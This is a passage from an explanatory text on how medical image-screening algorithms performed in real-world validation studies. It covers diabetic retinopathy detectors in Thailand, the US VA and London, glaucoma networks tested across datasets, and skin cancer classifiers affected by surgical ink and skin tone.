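Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist. The nurses differed in how well they recognised retinopathy. Confirmation could take up to ten weeks, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, while the new system was supposed to give a result in ten minutes.

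But the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. Engadget reports that Google had trained the algorithm on high-resolution images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a rejection rate of 8% to 39%, probably because clinics differed. Slow or failed internet connections also delayed results.

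The software rejected blurred or dark photographs, which was defensible because such flaws might hide disease. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that experienced clinicians can sometimes allow for these flaws, and that nurses became frustrated when they disagreed with the system about whether a photograph was usable.

At first, the study's rules required every patient with an unreadable photograph to see an ophthalmologist. This was a serious burden, because most Thai patients with diabetes live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work. Some would lose a day's pay for the trip even though their eyes were healthy. Google's team saw the problem and changed the rules so that a specialist first reviewed the photograph and the patient's records to decide whether the trip was necessary.

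The change would have spared some patients an unnecessary trip, although it did not make the algorithm more accurate. When the system could read the photograph, nurses could tell a patient about a positive result immediately, which led to quicker referrals.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Researchers have to decide how to count a rejected photograph, because it is neither a false alarm nor a missed case. Suppose 1,000 people attend screening, 100 of whom have referable disease. The software rejects the photographs of one person in five, whether or not they have the disease, and has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% on the rest.

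| What happens to the 200 people with rejected photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers leave them out | 95% (76 of 80) | 95% (684 of 720) | 112 |
| All go to a specialist | 96% (96 of 100) | 76% (684 of 900) | 312 |
| Nobody follows them up | 76% (76 of 100) | 96% (864 of 900) | 112 |

The software's output is the same in every row. If all 200 people go to a specialist, the programme finds slightly more disease than the first row shows, but 180 healthy people make the trip because of a bad photograph. If nobody follows up the 200, 20 people with the disease go untreated. A real programme would fall somewhere between the last two rows, because some patients could not travel.

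The example assumes that disease is equally common among people with readable and unreadable photographs. If people with the disease are harder to photograph, excluding unreadable photographs hides an even larger problem.

### The prospective Thai study

The field research took place alongside a study of the system's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports prospective results from nine primary care sites in the Thai programme. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the researchers assessed 7,940 patients for inclusion and analysed data from 7,651.

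The system gave its result while the patient was at the clinic. Regional retina specialists then reviewed every photograph as a safety measure, so a software mistake would not necessarily have affected a patient's care. Another panel of retina specialists provided the reference standard.

| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Software | Specialists who reviewed the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
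| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and there was no sign that the software achieved it by raising more false alarms. This is strong evidence that the software could detect serious disease in ordinary Thai clinics and that its success did not depend on carefully chosen photographs.

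The study's results do not remove the practical problems that the nurses described. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but this total combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling, unreadable photographs and poor eyesight, so the results do not show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph. The study also excluded patients whose eyes could not both be photographed, and it had no comparison group to show whether the system saved anyone's sight.

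The findings of the field study and the prospective study are compatible. The software read photographs as well as a specialist, but some clinics lacked a dark enough room, enough time or a good enough internet connection to provide it with readable ones. Google has since announced a partnership with Perceptra to provide about a million free AI-assisted screenings in poorer Thai communities over ten years.

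### Seven algorithms at Veterans Affairs

In April 2018, before Google's prospective study began, the US FDA cleared a detector called IDx-DR to give results without a specialist reading the photographs. In a trial with 900 participants at ten primary care sites, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for retinopathy worse than mild. Other companies followed with their own products, usually tested on patients they had chosen themselves.

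*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms on the same 311,604 images of 23,724 veterans, taken in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. The images came from Veterans Affairs (VA), the American health service for former members of the armed forces. The team invited 23 companies, but only five took part, on condition that their results were anonymous. All seven algorithms had regulatory approval or were in use somewhere.

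The results were worse than the companies had claimed. Sensitivity ranged from 50.98% to 85.90% and specificity from 60.42% to 83.69%, measured against the original VA grades. In the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*, Lee called it "alarming" that some of these products were already in use.

The original grades were imperfect, so the team had experts regrade 735 screening visits without seeing those grades. Measured against the experts, the VA's graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Algorithm G was the only one not significantly worse than the graders on either measure. Two others had a higher sensitivity (92.7%) but raised more false alarms.

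The low sensitivities need careful interpretation, because the VA asked the algorithms to do two things. They had to flag any retinopathy, including mild cases that many programmes would not refer, and they had to flag visits with unreadable photographs. Over all the visits, the original graders had recorded:

| VA screening visits | Seattle | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 21,797 | 13,104 |
| Any retinopathy | 2,990 (13.7%) | 1,614 (12.3%) |
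| Unreadable photographs | 3,537 (16.2%) | 324 (2.5%) |
| Share of visits to be flagged that were unreadable | 54% | 17% |

Across the two cities, 46% of the visits that an algorithm was supposed to flag had unreadable photographs. An algorithm that found every case of retinopathy but classed every unreadable photograph as disease-free would have had a sensitivity of only 54%. The published sensitivities therefore depend almost as much on judging image quality as on detecting disease.

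This also changes the comparison between the cities. Positive predictive values were higher in Seattle (42% to 63%) than in Atlanta (25% to 39%). The algorithms had more visits to flag correctly in Seattle, mainly because more of the photographs there were unreadable. Lee and colleagues suggest that retinopathy was more common in Seattle, at 29.95% against 14.79%, but those percentages include the unreadable visits. Without them, the two cities had similar amounts of retinopathy, and Atlanta had more of the severe kind.

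Staff in Atlanta routinely used drops to widen patients' pupils, which lets more light into the eye, while staff in Seattle did not. Atlanta's technicians also had extensive training and retook poor photographs. These practices probably explain most of the difference in photograph quality, though the patients differed too. Nearly half of the Atlanta patients were African American, compared with 12% in Seattle, and retinal colour varies with ancestry.

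Poor image quality and mild disease do not explain every error. On readable photographs in the regraded set, the VA's graders found every case of moderate or worse retinopathy, and three of the algorithms did about as well. Algorithm A missed 25.58% of the proliferative cases, the most advanced kind. The published figures imply that this was 11 of 43 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 40%, but even 15% would be dangerous in a program meant to work without a doctor.

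Lee and colleagues counted Google's 2016 study among those that processed or removed lower-quality photographs. In their own study, they gave the algorithms every photograph regardless of quality, which is closer to what a clinic would do.

### Eight systems in London

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran a larger comparison in England's national screening programme, and this time named the products (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, 2025). Eight of the 25 companies they invited agreed to take part. The photographs came from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in North East London in 2021 and 2022, and none had been used to develop the software.

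In England, staff widen every patient's pupils and up to three people grade the photographs. Under the proposal, the software would clear low-risk patients and send everyone else's photographs to a human grader. A false alarm would therefore add to the graders' work but would not by itself send the patient to hospital.

The reference standard was the final human grade. Referable disease meant moderate or worse retinopathy, or any grade with signs of disease in the macula, the centre of the retina. The table excludes visits that the human graders found unreadable, except in the last column.

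| System | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | Patients without referable disease flagged | All visits sent to a grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
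| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

All eight found at least 95.8% of proliferative disease, and even the one that flagged the most cases would have reduced graders' work by about a quarter. Most of the referable cases they missed had mild retinopathy with signs of disease in the macula. Human graders also often disagree about such cases.

Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the systems did as well as or better than the programme's first-line graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative retinopathy. That conclusion depends on how the graders' successes are counted. The first-line graders marked 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, but they noticed some retinopathy in 98.4%. The software got credit for flagging any retinopathy, so 98.4% is the fairer comparison, and only three of the eight systems beat it. But the graders had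 an advantage, because their grades often became the reference standard. A second person checked only 10% of the photographs in which the first-line grader had seen no retinopathy.

Every system's measured sensitivity fell when the team counted unreadable photographs as cases that needed flagging, with MONA's dropping from 84.2% to 75.2%. Judging by the counts, MONA flagged only a little over a third of the 5,622 visits that human graders had found unreadable, while NEC flagged more than four fifths. The problem in Thailand was that the software rejected too many photographs, but a program that rejects too few can give an all-clear to a patient whose retina nobody could see properly.

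The programme's staff also test eyesight, which can catch some of these patients. When Rudnicka and colleagues added a rule that anyone with reduced vision should go to a human grader, the systems' sensitivities for referable disease rose to between 87% and 99%, with only a modest increase in workload.

### Results by ethnic group and age

The London programme serves large White, Black and South Asian populations, so the team could check whether the software worked equally well for each. For moderate-to-severe and proliferative retinopathy, a system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole, and especially for false alarms.

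| | White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi: referable disease flagged | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| DRISTi: others flagged | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| EyeArt: referable disease flagged | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| EyeArt: others flagged | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |

DRISTi flagged White patients more often whether or not they had referable disease, possibly because their photographs generally scored higher against the same threshold. EyeArt gave false alarms less often for White patients. The eight systems showed no consistent bias against one group, but a programme that bought a single product would have that product's differences between groups.

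Age mattered more, with MONA finding 90.2% of referable disease in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over, even with unreadable photographs excluded. Human graders also did worse with older patients, probably because cataracts and small pupils make the retina harder to see. Better software might not remove the part of the decline that comes from the photographs.

### Why London looked better than Seattle and Atlanta

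Three of the companies in the VA study (Eyenuk, Retmarker and the maker of OphtAI) also took part in London. Their software may have improved between the two studies, but nobody can check this from the published results because the VA study did not identify the products.

A large part of the difference comes from what each study asked the software to find. The English results can be rescored roughly by the VA's rule, under which any retinopathy or unreadable photograph should be flagged. In London this applied to 69,769 visits, of which 39,668 had only mild retinopathy without macular disease. MONA flagged 44.1% of those mild cases and 75.2% of the referable and unreadable visits:

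(0.441 × 39,668 + 0.752 × 30,101) ÷ 69,769 ≈ 58%

By the same calculation, NEC would score about 96%, and the other six would fall between them. The VA's range was 51% to 86%. A product's sensitivity could therefore be 84% in London and 58% by this calculation, without any change to its software or photographs. The gap between the two studies is much smaller than the gap between their headline figures.

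The photographs were also better in London, where graders found those from 2.8% of visits unreadable, compared with 11% at the VA. The London team judged false alarms more leniently because a false alarm would only send a photograph to a grader. NEC flagged more than two thirds of patients without referable disease. That rate might be tolerable in a first filter, but it would make the system useless for deciding who should travel 100 kilometres to a specialist.

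Neither study tested a representative sample of the products on sale. Most of the invited companies declined, and those with weak products had the most reason to. The London results for serious disease are still good evidence for the products that took part. Algorithm A's misses at the VA remain an exception, because a change of definition cannot explain them, and they are a good reason to run a local trial before using a product.

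### What a new threshold can repair

Some systems in the English table seem to differ mainly in their thresholds. NEC detected nearly all the disease but flagged most people, while MONA flagged few people and missed more disease. Six of the eight products had a second approved threshold, designed to detect more severe disease with fewer false alarms.

But thresholds do not explain every difference. OphtAI found slightly more referable disease than DRISTi with far fewer false alarms, so DRISTi must have been worse at ranking these patients, at least near those thresholds.

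Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, measured how much a new threshold helps when a glaucoma detector is used on a different collection of retinal photographs. Glaucoma is a disease of the optic nerve, which is visible in these photographs. The researchers trained five network designs on each of three public datasets of 485 to 705 images and tested every network on the other two datasets.

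The average AUC fell from 0.913 on held-out images from the same dataset to 0.702 on images from the other datasets. The team then reset each network's threshold using 10% of the new images (48 to 70 photographs with known diagnoses). They chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity and tested it on the remaining images.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
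|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 83.1% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| New dataset, old threshold | 72.6% | 50.6% | 61.6% |
| New dataset, new threshold | 60.9% | 67.0% | 63.9% |

The new threshold reduced false alarms but missed more glaucoma, and the small gain in the average could be due to chance. Chest X-ray networks had more to gain from new thresholds at Stanford, because they still ranked patients well there. The glaucoma networks had lost much of their ability to rank patients, which changing the threshold cannot restore.

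Resetting the threshold helped most when the old one was far off. Networks trained on a dataset called ACRIMA flagged most of the images in another, RIM-ONE DL, with a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 18.7%. New thresholds balanced the two figures at about 60%, but a screening programme could not use a test that misses about four in ten cases and flags about four in ten healthy people.

Some of the old thresholds were arbitrary. Thirteen of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA perfectly separated the images used to choose the threshold, so many thresholds worked equally well on those images. Those thresholds would have given very different results on new photographs.

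Adjusting the images' colours helped more than changing the threshold. Rahman and colleagues matched the colours of every photograph to the average of the training images, which raised the AUC on new datasets from 0.702 to 0.755. Randomly varying colour and brightness during training worked about equally well. Colour differences seem to account for some of the drop in performance, but most of it remained. Training on two datasets together did not reliably help.

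No method worked on a fourth dataset, G1020. The networks' average AUC on it was 0.493, no better than guessing, and new thresholds made no difference. Networks trained on G1020 itself did hardly better, at 0.523. Doctors use the size of the hollow in the optic nerve to recognise glaucoma, but this size, measured from outlines supplied with the images, barely differed between G1020's healthy and diseased cases. The diagnoses supplied with G1020 may therefore be part of the problem, so a bad score on it is weak evidence against any particular detector.

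## Skin cancer classifiers, surgical ink and skin tone

Skin cancer, like diabetic eye disease, is often visible in a photograph, but photographs of skin vary much more than photographs of the retina because they can be taken from any distance, at any angle and in any light. Dermatologists also use a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that gives more uniform pictures. If a spot looks suspicious, they take a biopsy, and a pathologist's examination of the tissue is the reference standard.

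Skin cancer classifiers mainly target melanoma, which makes up fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but causes about 75% of skin cancer deaths. Five-year survival is over 99% if doctors find it at the earliest stage and about 14% if they find it at the latest stage.

### The Stanford network and the dermatologists

*Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) described a network that matched dermatologists. The Stanford team took a network already trained to recognise everyday objects and trained it further on 129,450 skin images covering 2,032 diseases. The images came from 18 online repositories and Stanford's own hospital.

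At least 21 dermatologists looked at each of three sets of biopsied lesions and said whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion or reassure the patient.

| Task | Cancers | Harmless lesions | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), photographs | 65 | 70 | 25 |
| Melanoma or ordinary mole, photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 |
| Melanoma or ordinary mole, dermatoscope images | 71 | 40 | 21 |

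The network's AUC was above 0.91 on every task. For most of the dermatologists, there was a threshold at which the network had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than they did.

Each task had only two possible answers, though, while a patient at a clinic could have any of the 2,032 diseases. When the network had to sort images into nine broad groups of disease, its accuracy was 55.4%. The task was also hard for two dermatologists, who scored 53.3% and 55.0%.

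The team had also removed blurred and distant images from the test sets. The test images came from Stanford, a library in Edinburgh and the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and the paper lists all three among the sources of its whole collection. The comparison was therefore probably closer to an internal test than to external validation, although the team took care not to include pictures of the same lesion in both the training and test data.

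Esteva and colleagues wrote that the network still needed testing in real clinics, on the full range of lesions doctors see. Without that range, spectrum bias could have made the network look more accurate than it was, as it had with the early blood tests. The researchers also expected phones to make such programs available to people without a dermatologist.

### Purple ink around a mole

Surgeons often mark the skin with gentian violet, a purple dye, before they operate. A mole marked for removal is more likely than most to be a melanoma, so a classifier can learn to predict melanoma from the ink rather than from the mole itself.

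Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how surgical ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its makers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermatoscope images. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the ink out by hand. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

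| Images | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% (76.0% to 89.8%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% (36.7% to 55.2%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% (92.1% to 99.0%) | 0.993 |

The network flagged more than half of the harmless moles when they were marked with ink. The AUC fell much less than the specificity because the ink raised the scores of both melanomas and harmless moles, which kept most of the ranking intact. A higher threshold could have restored the specificity if every image had ink on it, but no single threshold would suit a clinic that photographs some moles before marking them and others afterwards.

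Cropping worked better than leaving the ink off, so it must have done more than remove the ink. Perhaps the surrounding skin contained other misleading features, or the network did better when the mole filled the picture. But the experiment included only 23 melanomas, so the true sensitivity after cropping could be as low as 86%.

### Why the same mole twice is better than two hospitals

Suppose that researchers had instead compared a hospital that marks moles before photographing them with one that doesn't, and had found the same specificities of 46% and 84%. The ink might explain the gap, but so might other differences between the hospitals. The first hospital might photograph only moles that are due for surgery, which look more like melanomas than most, or it might have a different camera or older patients. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded.

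Winkler and colleagues compared two pictures of each mole. The patient, the diagnosis and the mole's shape and colour were the same in both, so none of them could explain a change in the score.

Pairing also makes chance easier to rule out. The number of flagged moles rose from 17 to 58, so at least 41 moles must have changed from cleared to flagged. More could have changed in both directions, up to 58 that became flagged and 17 that became cleared. If ink had no effect, the two kinds of change would be equally likely, and even a split of 58 to 17 would occur less than once in 100,000 experiments.

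The experiment shows that ink raised the scores, but not why the network responds to ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that it learned to do so because ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images. Confirming this would require training several networks with different amounts of ink on the melanomas, much as Zech's team varied the pneumonia rates of two hospitals.

Rulers may cause the same problem. A doctor worried about a spot may lay a ruler beside it to record its size, so rulers may also be more common in photographs of cancers. It is even easier to compare images of the same spot with and without a ruler, because a computer can add the ruler to an existing photograph. Physician's Weekly describes a test of this kind on Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network, in which researchers superimposed scale bars from different manufacturers on images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas.

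Evidence from unpaired photographs is harder to interpret. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, looked for a link between errors and the presence of rulers or markings. They found none for two algorithms or for dermatologists. A third algorithm, modelled on Esteva's network, was wrong somewhat more often when an image had them (a correlation of −0.20). But the photographs with rulers showed different lesions from those without, and the lesions shown with rulers may have been harder to classify.

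### 656 biopsied lesions

Daneshjou's study mainly aimed to find out how well such algorithms work on dark skin. At the time, no public collection contained biopsy-proven skin cancers on dark skin. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a 2024 review, reports that only 2.1% of the images in the datasets examined for skin type were labelled with it, so developers often could not check how well their algorithms worked on different skin types.

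The Stanford team therefore assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset, 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford biopsied between 2010 and 2020. They graded each patient's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that the scale was never meant as a general measure of skin tone, so it is a rough tool here. The dataset has 208 images of light skin (I and II), 241 of intermediate skin and 207 of dark skin (V and VI).

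The team tried to match each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. When they couldn't, they accepted a related diagnosis to keep the proportion of cancers about the same in both groups.

They then ran three algorithms on the photographs. One, ModelDerm, is available online. The team trained the other two, using sources similar to Esteva's for DeepDerm and a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscope images for HAM 10000. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, and the team combined their votes.

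| AUC | Original test | All 656 images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. At the threshold chosen on its original test set, it flagged 23% of the cancers there and 32% of the harmless lesions. HAM 10000 could still rank cancers above harmless lesions to some extent, but at its old threshold it flagged only 6% of all the cancers.

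### Dark skin or rarer cancers?

The matched groups still had different mixes of cancers. Common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The other 32 were uncommon, a category that included Kaposi sarcoma and cancers that had spread to the skin from elsewhere. An algorithm trained mostly on common cancers could miss these on skin of any colour.

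The published figures allow a rough separation of the two effects. DeepDerm found 5 of the 16 common cancers on dark skin and 6 of the 32 uncommon ones. If the cancers on dark skin had been divided between common and uncommon in the same proportions as those on light skin, its sensitivity would have been:

(42 × 5/16 + 7 × 6/32) ÷ 49 ≈ 29%

The same calculation works for ModelDerm and the dermatologists. HAM 10000 flagged too little for it to mean anything.

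| Sensitivity | Light skin | Dark skin | Dark skin, with light skin's mix of cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% | 22% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 29% |
| Three dermatologists | 84% | 40% | 58% |

(The text of the paper's preprint gives the dermatologists' sensitivities as 72% and 59%, but its table gives 84% and 40%, and only those fit the reported statistical test.)

The rarer cancers account for about a third of ModelDerm's gap, a seventh of DeepDerm's and two fifths of the dermatologists'. Both algorithms and the dermatologists also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin, so part of the remaining gap comes from their effectively using a higher threshold for calling a lesion cancer there. One of the London eye programs similarly flagged Black patients less often, whether or not they had disease.

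The AUC does not depend on the threshold. For common diagnoses alone, ModelDerm's AUC was about the same on light and dark skin (0.68 and 0.70), as was the dermatologists' (0.80 and 0.81). DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62) still did worse on dark skin. Those two models were trained mainly on images of white patients, while ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients. This is consistent with unfamiliar skin causing the difference, but there were only 16 common cancers on dark skin, so the confidence intervals overlap widely.

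Skin tone and rare disease do not explain most of the fall from the original tests. On images of common diagnoses on light skin, the most favourable group, the three algorithms had AUCs of 0.68, 0.64 and 0.75. The drop from the original tests to these scores made up between two thirds and nine tenths of each algorithm's total drop.

Some of the remaining drop must come from the choice of harmless lesions. Doctors don't usually biopsy a mole that looks harmless, so every benign lesion in the collection had raised concern. HAM 10000 was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on dermatoscope images, whereas these were ordinary photographs, typically taken with a phone from about six inches away. Unfamiliar clinics are a less likely cause for DeepDerm. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an earlier report on 440 of the images, that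 DeepDerm's training data included pictures from the same sites.

The best program in the 2019 ISIC challenge had a balanced accuracy (average accuracy across all diagnoses) of 82.0% on familiar kinds of images. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that this fell to 58.8% on a set designed to be more like clinical practice, and that diagnoses missing from the training data were especially difficult.

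### Further training on diverse images

The team next tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further on new images. They used 60% of the diverse collection for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. They couldn't fine-tune ModelDerm because they had access only to its output.

| AUC | Light skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, before | Dark skin, after |
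|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The gap between light and dark skin disappeared, and on dark skin both networks scored higher than the dermatologists' 0.62. This is an encouraging result from a few hundred photographs. The team had also tried three training methods that are supposed to even out performance between groups, without adding any new images, and DeepDerm's AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. (Those methods need to know which group each image belongs to. Nobody had labelled the skin tones in the old training data, so the team used the source of each image as a stand-in.)

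However, fine-tuning made the diverse collection part of the development data, so the "after" scores come from an internal test. Each test set had only about ten cancers on dark skin, and all 20 repetitions drew on the same 48. The networks may also have learned to recognise the uncommon cancers that made up most of those 48, rather than becoming better at classifying images of dark skin in general. Testing on photographs from a different hospital could distinguish between these explanations.

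The dermatologists' results suggest another reason a network can do badly on dark skin. Developers often label training images by having dermatologists judge the photographs, without biopsies. If the dermatologists miss more cancers on dark skin, the network will learn to classify such cancers as harmless. Adding more photographs labeled this way would not correct the error.

A lack of suitable training images can harm any group. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* also describes an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian skin that did poorly on white American patients. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports that the AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin across the studies it pooled, similar to ModelDerm's gap of 0.09 before adjusting for rarer cancers.

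### Clinics and phones since 2023

Newer systems have held up fairly well with specialists, but much less clearly on phones. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 prospective studies of dermatoscope images, with more than 2,500 participants, and found that AI and dermatologists performed about equally well. Prospective studies are much better evidence than tests on stored images, but the reviewers found a high risk of bias in how these studies chose their patients and ran the AI.

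A study that enrolls only patients due for a biopsy gets a firm diagnosis for every lesion, but it can't show what the algorithm would do with the melanomas that dermatologists overlook, or with the many ordinary moles that nobody would biopsy. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) enrolled patients who were about to have a biopsy to exclude melanoma, and fixed their threshold in advance, aiming for 95% sensitivity. In *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting*, Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues (2023) also admitted people who had come for a preventive skin examination, which is closer to screening, though all of them were at one specialist hospital in Graz.

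Classifiers generally perform worse outside specialist clinics. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found the highest AUCs in specialist settings and the lowest on smartphones. A phone user has no dermatologist to choose which spots to photograph, and often takes the picture in poor light.

The best result for a phone app comes from Swedish primary care, where doctors using one detected every invasive melanoma, according to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2026 meta-analysis. This result measures the doctors and the app together. It also means little unless it is based on a large number of melanomas, which are rare in general practice.

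The same meta-analysis describes a test of Aysa, a consumer app, in a semi-urban part of India. Across 12 categories of skin disease, the app's top three suggestions included the correct one 86.1% of the time. For malignant tumours, the "top sensitivity" was 10%, presumably counting only the first suggestion. The app would usually have pointed someone with skin cancer towards something else, even though it would probably have helped someone with a rash.

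## What the failures have in common and where they differ

The table compares nine detectors from the seven cases. In the last column, "score" means the detector could not rank patients well enough. "Threshold" means it still ranked them well but its cut-off was in the wrong place.

| Case | First result | Later result | What changed | Main cause | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytoanalyzer (Pap smears) | Missed 0 of 21 positive smears | Would have missed 6 of 58 | New smears | Too few positive cases; clumps of white cells | Threshold and score |
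| CEA (bowel cancer) | Positive in 35 of 36 cancers and no healthy people | Positive in 46 of 56 cancers and 20 of 26 patients with colitis or ileitis | Comparison patients had inflamed bowels | Clear cases only | Score |
| Protein pattern (ovarian cancer) | Found 50 of 50 cancers, with 3 false alarms among 66 controls | Results generally did not carry over to other data sets | Chips, calibration and patients | Probably sample handling tied to diagnosis | Score |
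| Computer-aided detection (mammograms) | 49 cancers found instead of 41 | 4.20 per 1,000 instead of 4.15, with recalls up from 10.1% to 13.2% | Many radiologists in ordinary practice | Readers could not use the marks | Reader |
| Pneumonia detector | AUC 0.931 | AUC 0.815 | New hospital system | Hospital tied to label | Score |
| COVID-19 detectors | AUC 0.992 and 0.995 | AUC 0.76 and 0.70 | Images from other collections | Source tied to label | Score |
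| Google's eye detector | Sensitivity 96.8% on readable stored photographs | More than a fifth of photographs rejected | Hurried photography in poor light | Image quality | Workflow |
| Skin classifier, inked moles | Specificity 84.1% | Specificity 45.8% | Ink around the same moles | Probably ink tied to melanoma | Threshold |
| DeepDerm (skin) | AUC 0.88 | AUC 0.56, and 0.50 on dark skin | Harder lesions, more dark skin, rarer cancers | Clearer cases at first; missing groups | Score |

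In six of the nine rows the score itself was at fault, so a new threshold would not have been enough.

### Seven causes and their repairs

A shortage of positive cases is the simplest cause to fix. Developers who set a cut-off at the lowest score among *n* positive cases should expect to miss one in every *n* + 1 new positive cases. For the Cytoanalyzer's 21 positive smears, that is 4.5%. Reducing it to 1% would have required 99 positive smears, or about 19,000 smears in all at the rate of disease in the 1959–60 trial. The later studies of pneumonia and surgical ink also had too few positive cases, but this made their findings uncertain and did not cause the failures.

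The development data for CEA needed to include patients a doctor would be unsure about, not just more cases of the same kinds. DeepDerm had a similar problem half a century later, when it was tested on harmless lesions that had all worried a dermatologist enough for a biopsy. Its developers could retrain it, but this was impossible for CEA because it is a single protein that inflamed bowels also release.

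In the ovarian cancer spectra, the pneumonia and COVID-19 detectors, and the Newfoundland mammography experiment, the source of a sample was correlated with its label. To avoid this, developers need both diseased and healthy people from every hospital, and laboratories need to process the two groups' samples in mixed order. The cough recordings had a similar problem, because the way volunteers joined the study linked infection to symptoms.

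None of the examples from before 2002 clearly has this cause, probably because the designers of the older detectors chose measurements already linked to cancer. The designers of the Cytoanalyzer chose large, dark nuclei because cancer cells have them, and the Montreal group chose CEA because tumours produce it. Careless handling can bias a hand-picked measurement too, but a program that searches thousands of measurements for anything that separates two groups will find a difference in handling if there is one.

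When new equipment or poor images cause a detector to fail, the repair depends on whether it still ranks patients well. If it does, a new threshold can be enough, as with the chest X-ray networks at Stanford, but a new threshold couldn't fix the glaucoma networks, which no longer ranked patients well. Sometimes it is easier to improve the image, as Pap smear laboratories did with liquid-based slides and the eye clinics in Atlanta did with pupil drops and trained photographers.

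When a group is missing from the data, developers need to add cases from that group, labeled by biopsy or another method that works as well for that group as for others. Adding a few hundred photographs closed DeepDerm's performance gap between light and dark skin, although only in an internal test. The pneumothorax detector's data lacked a group that is harder to notice, patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. Developers can't collect more cases from a group until someone thinks to label it.

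Lower prevalence differs from the other causes because the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It would have made the ovarian cancer test unusable on its own for general screening. Retraining helps only if it raises specificity. Otherwise a programme has to restrict the test to people at higher risk, whether the test is a Pap smear in 1959 or a phone app now.

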